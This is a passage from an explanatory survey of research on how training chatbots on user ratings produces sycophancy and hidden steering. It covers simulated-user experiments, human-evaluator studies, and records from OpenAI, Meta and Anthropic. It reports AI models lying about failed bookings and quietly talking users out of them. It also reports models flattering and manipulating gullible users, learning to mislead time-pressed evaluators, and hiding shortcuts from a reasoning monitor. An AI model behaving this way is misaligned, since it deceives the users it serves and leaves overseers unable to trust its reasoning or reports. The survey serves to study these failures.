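A company would not normally train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in standard safety examples, in which people had marked the more harmless of two replies. This helped little, even when the safety examples made up three quarters of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and discard any it considered harmful before the update. They tried several versions of this judge, including one with a written set of principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5, and one that turned rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Screening often reduced the harm but failed in two ways, and no version of the judge was clearly best.

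In therapy talk and political questions, the judge worked as intended, and the conversations it passed were much less harmful than average. The chatbot still became harmful, apparently because it extrapolated from borderline cases to more extreme behavior. A chatbot can learn to be indulgent from training in which slightly more indulgent replies beat slightly less indulgent ones, even if none of the examples is outrageous.

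In booking assistance, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, and the judge failed to detect this. The judge had access to the tool's error messages, and its instructions explained that hiding such errors from the user was deceptive. In one example, a user wants two tickets for *Swan Lake* but worries that it might be slow. The ticket system is down for maintenance. Instead of saying so, the chatbot remarks that the ballet's slower pace isn't for everyone and offers to look for something more exciting.

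A user discovers a false booking confirmation on arriving without a ticket. The user may never notice the effect of a remark that discouraged them from booking, because they already had doubts and there is no booking to fail. The judge stood in for an alert user, and training shifted the model towards behaviour that the judge let through. This matches the illustrative calculation, in which penalties for noticed steering leave less noticeable steering in place.

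Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related effect that Google found by accident in a small training run, separate from any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less. The parallel with steering is loose because no user was involved, but here too, training on what an overseer could see made it a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

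### What standard tests detected

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, all scored so that lower is better. One sycophancy test measures how far a model's quiz accuracy shifts when the user hints at an answer. The other measures how far its feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution shifts when the user claims to have written it or to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes each unfinished sentence 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences that get at least one toxic completion.

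| Chatbot | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

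The chatbot that lied about bookings scored the same as the original. The one trained on therapy conversations with added safety data looked safer than the original on every test, but it still encouraged users' harmful wishes.

These tests detect some of the problem, since two of the openly agreeable chatbots scored worse on the quiz test. They miss the rest because they include no failed bookings or profiles of gullible users. To find the problem, an evaluator would need conversations like the ones in training, and for a commercial product, probably only the company has those.

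### How much of the behaviour was covert

Most of the behaviors the chatbots learned were crude enough for users to notice. A user can tell when a chatbot gives him the permission he sought to take heroin, or when it flatters his politics, so these are examples of sycophancy rather than undetected steering. Users can't detect the chatbots' lies about bookings when they give their ratings, but they find out soon afterward.

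The discouraging remarks and the action-advice chatbot's tendency to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice come closer to undetected steering. But Williams and colleagues did not ask the simulated users whether they had noticed any influence, so there is no measured detection rate. The best evidence that the steering was subtle is that GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag these replies, but it was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger judge might catch more of them.

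The chatbots also seldom appeared to manipulate users deliberately. When one of them wrote out its reasoning before replying, some passages did look like deliberate manipulation, but more often it rationalized the harmful advice as being in the user's interest.

The experiment does not test the bookshop's problem. Its rewards came only from the user's ratings, so the chatbot had no separate reason to favour a product or an opinion. The experiment shows that training on ratings can create harmful influence, but not what ratings would do to a bias that came from pre-training or from an operator's instruction.

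### Thanks for work that failed

Feedback can also go wrong when users have no weakness to exploit and are simply polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempt 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. He ran 127 simulations, each covering between two weeks and a year. In those that used user feedback, the judge was a separate small model that was given the user's request and reaction but not the attempt.

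Some of the models handled customer service tasks, where success depended on making the right changes in a database. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, saw the conversation but not the database. The judge generally understood the customers correctly, but the customers were often thanking the assistant for something it had not done. In one case, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the assistant had failed to complete the task. Across both model sizes, only 89 of the 444 conversations accepted for training (20%) had succeeded.

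These models failed most of their tasks anyway, so that figure does not mean that customers preferred failure. One of the larger models succeeded at 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days, so a 20% success rate among accepted conversations suggests that thanks carried almost no information about whether the work was done. In some cases, customers may have been more likely to approve when the assistant failed. Before any training, the judge detected approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of completed ones. The assistant should refuse some airline requests, and few customers thank an assistant for refusing.

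Over 30 days, the larger models that learned from reactions fell from 23% to 4% on the test tasks. Similar models that learned only from verified successes also fell, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, Kongsilp could not rule out that the gap was due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the models that learned from verified successes reached 35% and those that learned from reactions dropped to 2%. The smaller models that learned from reactions accepted few lessons and did no worse overall than those that learned from verified successes.

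In the shopping runs, simulated users could see whether the assistant had bought the right thing. Models that learned from the true outcome improved from about 13 out of 100 to about 62 in a week and stayed there. Some users called a purchase perfect only when it was perfect. Models that learned from those users' reactions, with at most seven lessons, averaged 40 after two weeks, compared with 14 for models that did not learn.

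Kongsilp then made the shoppers more polite, and three of five runs collapsed on the first day. Each of those three had learned from one to three failures in which the user left with nothing but warmly thanked the assistant for trying. He rebuilt the judge so that it first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of the next five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from the true outcome. By day 60 the scores of those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 for reasons he does not know, even though at most a tenth of their lessons were failures.

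Across 97 two-week shopping runs, models whose lessons included a larger share of failures tended to finish with lower scores (rank correlation ρ = −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives a cleaner comparison because every model started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs set up to learn from reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those finished between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and finished at 6, and the rest finished at 28 or above.

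Customer service and shopping differed not only in what users could see but also in their tasks, simulated people and starting success rates. A better test would let the same customers see the database in half the runs. The damage was to competence, and a collapsed shopping model had mostly stopped buying things. The runs show that feedback can fail without gullible users or a clever assistant, because sincere thanks from people who do not know that a model failed can teach it to repeat its failures.

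### Human evaluators and a disputed result

None of those ratings and reactions came from real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported earlier tests of trained models on 45 people. One model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one.

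The evaluators judged the results but did not supply the training signal. For the stories, the reward came from a model trained either on human judgements of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests.

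| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so people approved more often without getting better work. The story model became better at inventing quotations and statistics and at keeping its arguments consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had detected a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than guessing.

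Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the story results and seriously challenged them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward models never received the stories. The model in training received only the opening of each story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could reward only persuasive arguments.

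Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again hid the stories from the reward model and shortened them for the model in training, accuracy stayed near chance. Unlike in their rerun of the original set-up, however, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also depend on the older model. Carroll, who jointly led the simulated-user experiments, and his co-authors do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

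*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that it withheld the stories from the reward model because people in a hurry can't check a long document either. The second point is partly convincing, since a rater without the story is the partly informed rater that the theory describes. But it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the story too. Without the story, that model could not earn a high rating honestly, much as in the experiment with the permanently broken booking tool.

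The programming result is less doubtful. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment. They also did not show people the corrected story model's answers, so it is unknown whether the 28% it still got wrong had become more convincing.

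## Experiments on whether people prefer assistants that agree with them

Wen's evaluators approved wrong answers partly because they had little time to check them. People can also approve of an answer because it agrees with their views, and more time to check it would not necessarily change that.

### Agreement in early preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found all five sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

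To test whether people prefer responses that agree with them, researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which response people had picked. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be picked.

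If an agreeable response has a 56% chance of beating its rival, the corresponding reward gap is 0.24 points. In the idealised account of RLHF, with β = 0.1, this gap would multiply the agreeable response's odds against its rival by about 11. In practice, some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but they were already present when that stage began. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses made two kinds of sycophancy less common, possibly because the reward model also rewarded other qualities.

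Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test because the agreeable replies were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder topics. Because they did not hold the misconceptions, their errors show that a falsehood can be convincing but don't show that people like to hear their own views repeated.

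*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 13 versions of open models from five families abandon a stated answer when the user objects. This behavior was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training includes more than preference data, so this alone doesn't show that ratings caused the behavior.

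Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave similar tests to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Its accuracy on a truthfulness test was 59.6% after repeated pressure from a user who defended a wrong answer, and 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first.

### Four sets of experiments with users

In 2025 and 2026, four research teams tested how people react when an assistant takes their side on something they care about, which none of the tests above shows.

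Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts. In two experiments, participants imagined they had written a post whose author Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took the author's side or did not. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

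Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes their three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The experiments had 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183 participants. People discussed subjects such as gun control or abortion with a chatbot that validated their views or one that challenged them, while a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The first two experiments also included a chatbot with no special instructions.

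Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added an assistant that presented several perspectives without taking a side. Their five main studies had 3,075 participants, including 1,364 in a three-week experiment. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, one with its default behaviour, and two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. In their study, 200 people discussed policy questions and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

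### Changes in beliefs and intentions

The table shows how much the affirming replies in Cheng's study changed people's answers compared with the disapproving replies. People rated trust on a scale from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
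| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who got a disapproving reply from the assistant, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got an affirming one.

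These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but people often read such replies as tacit approval.

Rathje's control group makes it possible to measure the effects of agreement and disagreement separately. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the result for the sycophantic chatbot may not apply to an ordinary assistant.

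Other effects disappeared when researchers compared the sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that the disapproving replies may account for part of Cheng's effect, although blaming the other person is not the same as feeling in the right. Over three weeks, the sycophantic assistant also had no significant effect on intellectual humility (*d* = 0.01, where *d* is a difference in standard deviations) or on how people rated themselves against the average person (*d* = 0.06). By contrast, Rathje and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's views of themselves.

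The three-week experiment found a small effect on people's lives outside the chat. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people who used the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one (*d* = 0.20). People who used the sycophantic assistant also came closer to treating it as equal to friends and family for advice.

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions, but with around 50 people per version, they could have missed a modest effect. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default one. The evidence for an overall difference between versions weakened, however, after they corrected for testing several outcomes.

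An assistant can make people more certain of a mistaken view without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who has a hypothesis *h\** and sees examples that the assistant has selected. If the user takes an example *d* for a fair sample of the world, it multiplies the odds of *h\** against a rival *h* by p(*d* | *h\**)/p(*d* | *h*). A sycophantic assistant instead draws examples from those the user would expect if *h\** were true. On average, the logarithm of the multiplier then satisfies

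$$\mathbb{E}_{d\sim p(d\mid h^*)}\left[\log\frac{p(d\mid h^*)}{p(d\mid h)}\right]\geq 0$$

so the user's confidence tends to rise whether or not *h\** is true. Suppose someone guesses that a hidden rule allows only even numbers, when it actually allows any whole number. If the assistant offers 2, 8 and 14, every example obeys the real rule and makes the wrong guess look better.

Rathje's third experiment supports this account. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme than the disagreeable one did when both supplied facts, but not when one only validated users and the other only disagreed with them. A user who checked each fact might find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in the facts the chatbot left out.

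### Whether people noticed

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, complained that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. The four sets of experiments partly fill that gap. None reports how many people realised that the assistant had influenced them, though they measured related things.

People can recognise when an assistant agrees with them, but they often don't regard the agreement as a bias. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how much their assistant had validated or challenged them, the answers matched the instructions each assistant had received. Rathje's participants, however, judged the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

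Cheng's participants often described the affirming assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants described the disapproving assistant this way about as often. This result is weaker than Rathje's because it shows that people failed to tell the two apart rather than that they favoured the one that agreed with them. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, affirming replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

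A user who calls an assistant unbiased may still have noticed its influence. They might know that a conversation made them more certain and believe that the arguments justified it. Whether they noticed may make little difference to their feedback, because a user who considers the influence fair has no reason to give a lower rating.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. The label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed participants' judgement of the conflict, even though they rated its quality 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it.

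### Ratings and choices

Cheng's participants rated affirming replies higher on every measure in the table. Rathje's participants also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and more often chose to interact with them. Those results could partly reflect a dislike of criticism, but Ibrahim and colleagues found the same preference when a neutral assistant was available. After short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 500 people chose the one they most wanted to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

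People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. In another experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (*d* = 0.54) but not significantly higher on practical advice and new perspectives (*d* = 0.07). A question about information quality might therefore reward agreement less than a general thumbs up would. Rewording the question does not entirely solve the problem, though, since participants in the three-week experiment rated sycophantic conversations as more helpful, and Cheng's participants rated affirming replies as better quality.

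In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, the accuracy-first version scored 0.64 points lower than the default on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust, on five-point scales. Its feedback improved the emails about as much as feedback from the other versions did. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone.

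Most of these results concern what people said they would do, and people who say they would use an assistant again may not return a month later. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in how many messages people exchanged.

### When flattery becomes obvious

The two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini did not score significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. The default was already agreeable, so it may have agreed with people as much as they wanted. The samples were also small.

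Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people read and rate conversations between a chatbot and someone else. The ratings separated sycophancy into three parts: obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), excitement, and uncritical agreement. Obsequiousness was associated with unfavourable views of the chatbot and excitement with favourable ones, while uncritical agreement had no clear association with either. These are correlations, and readers may spot flattery more easily when someone else is receiving it. Still, the results suggest that people dislike fawning more than they dislike agreement.

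*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) proposes that an assistant may seem supportive when it adopts a user's view, but that the user may see it as insincere and trust it less if that view contradicts the facts or the assistant's earlier answers.

Online discussions of ChatGPT show a similar split. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions it analysed and positive feelings about it in about 10%. Only 1.3% described a loss of trust. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed. These figures come from people who commented on the behaviour, so they don't show how many users never noticed it.

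If users penalise fawning but not quiet agreement, training on their ratings will favour an assistant that agrees without fawning. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update, which shows that companies can also act against flattery once it becomes obvious.

### Agreement and an outside goal

A sycophantic assistant pushes people further towards what they already think, whereas an assistant with an outside goal, such as selling a particular publisher's books, pushes everyone in the same direction. People who lean the other way may rate it lower because they prefer assistants that agree with them.

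Rathje's disagreeable chatbot changed attitudes about as much as the sycophantic one did, but people liked it less and considered it highly biased. In that case, people did penalise influence in their ratings. However, the chatbot challenged people openly, and an assistant with a hidden sponsor would have good reason not to. Many buyers also have no opinion for such an assistant to contradict.

Suppose, as an invented example, that agreeing with a buyer's preference raises a rating by 0.2 points and opposing it lowers the rating by the same amount. If 10% of buyers lean towards the sponsored book, 30% prefer another and 60% have no preference, an assistant that recommends the sponsored book to everyone lowers its average rating by 0.04 points. If it instead gives in to the 30% and promotes the sponsored book to everyone else, it raises its average by 0.08 points. An assistant that agreed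 with every buyer who had a preference and was even-handed with the rest would gain the same 0.08 points, so nobody could tell from the average ratings that one of the two was steering the undecided 60%.

The assistant would have to recognise which users were undecided. Williams's chatbots learned a similar skill, treating gullible users differently from independent ones, but only because their training rewarded it.

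Flattery could also offset the drop in ratings when an assistant opposes someone's view. In Rathje's third experiment, people enjoyed the chatbot mainly because it validated them, but their attitudes changed mainly because it gave them one-sided facts. An assistant could in principle praise a buyer's taste while presenting only the facts that favour the sponsored book. The experiment did not test a chatbot that validated people while giving them facts against their view, so it is unknown whether praise would have kept its ratings up.

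## Records from deployed assistants at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

People in those experiments talked to an assistant because researchers had asked them to. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published findings about people who were using an assistant for their own purposes. None of the companies reports asking users whether they had noticed any influence, so the findings don't include detection rates. They do show which signals revealed a fault in a live product and which missed it.

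### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" as a joke, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

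The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, and others involved ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

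The table combines OpenAI's account of its checks with what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, preferences | Users preferred the new version's responses |
| A/B test, return visits | Users were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that something was off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |
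| Public reaction after release | Immediate complaints about flattery |

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had warned about sycophancy. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI went ahead with the update because the people who had tried it liked it.

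Users eventually exposed the fault, but mainly through public complaints rather than the measures that had guided the release. Neither account explains why the public reacted so differently from people in the A/B test. OpenAI's most vocal users may have different tastes from the average user. Publicity may also have helped, because someone who hears that her business plan is brilliant can't tell from that one reply whether ChatGPT says the same to everybody, but she can once other people post the praise they got for terrible ideas. Such posts only help if the behaviour is recognisable in a screenshot. A recommendation of one decent book over another would look unremarkable however many people posted it.

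How much of the flattery came from the thumbs data is less clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI was less definite in its own published account, and neither account gives results for the same update without the thumbs reward. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, although it predated the thumbs reward. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same of "the last couple of" updates.

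User approval may have shaped that version in another way. According to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, and ChatGPT showed users such pairs millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on those choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But the model was so successful with users that engineers kept using the choices, even though some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

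Meta ran something close to the comparison missing from OpenAI's account. Han and colleagues compared chatbots that differed only in how much predicted hearts counted towards the reward. The heaviest weighting raised hearts by 28% in a live test. It also lowered scores for helpfulness and safety, and made the tone more positive and bubbly. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people tend not to react warmly to a refusal.

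Yet it predicted hearts very well. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users, so the problem did not come from Meta misjudging what people would approve of. Han and colleagues did not measure flattery or agreement directly, so their result supports OpenAI's explanation only in a general way.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

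In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and give direct feedback. In August it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback, but it did not describe the change. It also said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, rather than just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It still tracked whether users came back daily, weekly or monthly, because it saw this as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

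The April update doesn't fit that reasoning well, because people in the A/B test came back to the flattering version more often. They might have tired of it within a month or two, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update after four days, too soon to find out.

GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, as the April critics had wanted, but some users complained that it was colder. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day, or 0.1% of daily users. A count of daily users can't show whether they wanted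 a warm assistant or a sycophantic one.

### Why Meta kept clicks out of the direct reward

Meta has published results from a much longer series of releases. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, eight of which they released between August 2024 and March 2025, after the product's public launch. They wanted to increase engagement, which they measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in a test week on which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engage at all.

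Most of the reward came from a model trained on paid annotators' judgements of which response was more engaging. The models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation generally gave higher scores to the same versions, but the team concluded from a small study that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward.

Two of the reasons were users' habits, described earlier, of saving the thumbs-up for a final answer or a friendly goodbye. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict clicks by recognising the activity without learning much about the response. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

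In all these cases the user's reaction may be sincere, but training attributes it to the wrong thing. The same problem would weaken a penalty for steering. If a shopper gets a slanted recommendation, grows suspicious three messages later and clicks thumbs down, her click counts against the assistant's last message. Nie and colleagues give no figures for most of these biases, so it is hard to know how much they would matter in a system that tried to correct for them.

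### Version 12

For each new version, the team calculated a win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's response to the same prompt. They did this separately for conversations with the public and with internal testers. The table compares these win rates, which served as predictions, with the A/B test results for the last six versions.

| Version | Win rate, public conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
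|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest predicted score on public conversations but the worst results when the public used it. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They say reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of responses that the reward model had little training data on, so a high score no longer reliably indicated quality.

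Other results from the same project make this plausible because they show a reward model going out of date quickly, which makes it easy to exploit. The model was trained on comparisons up to mid-November 2024, and on a batch of live chats from late December it matched annotators' choices only 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If this explanation is right, version 12 could have failed in the same way without any thumbs-up data from users, because its main reward came from annotators. Nie and colleagues cite the failure as a reason to keep the click models out of the direct reward, but they don't say how much those models contributed to version 12's training.

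After version 12, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. The evidence for that limit is weak, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on public conversations and still produced large gains. A better warning sign might be the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 points for the other five. But any rule is close to a guess when there is only one failure to learn from.

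Live engagement data revealed the problem that the reward model had missed. This supports watching what users do, although the drop in depth was barely distinguishable from zero (the 95% interval runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%). It is less clear what users disliked. Nie and colleagues mention heavy use of emojis, but their figures show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's responses, fewer than the 20.2% for version 10.

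The test could catch version 12 because people used it less, so it would have missed steering that people enjoyed. Higher engagement is not evidence of steering, though. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7%, presumably because people like making pictures.

A smaller experiment by Nie and colleagues is closer to the problem of hidden influence. They removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so that it could not reward or penalise them, and then trained the chatbot for 120 steps. The average number of emojis per response still more than doubled, from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Another possibility is that the reward model gave higher scores to a cheerful tone, and the chatbot used more emojis as it became more cheerful.

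### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Anthropic's evidence comes from ratings of individual conversations rather than tests of whole versions. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to search Claude conversations for three kinds of risk.

- Claude might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming that her relatives are spying on her.
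- It might replace her own value judgements, for example by declaring that her partner is toxic and that she deserves better.
- It might take over actions that ought to reflect her values, for example by writing a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

They call this "disempowerment potential" because they can rarely tell from a transcript whether the user ended up worse off. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases of each kind occurred in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations.

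Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of these. The researchers compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk. They also looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user adopting a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

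| What the classifier found | Thumbs-up rate compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | Above |
| Potential to distort value judgements | Above |
| Potential to distort actions | Above |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above |
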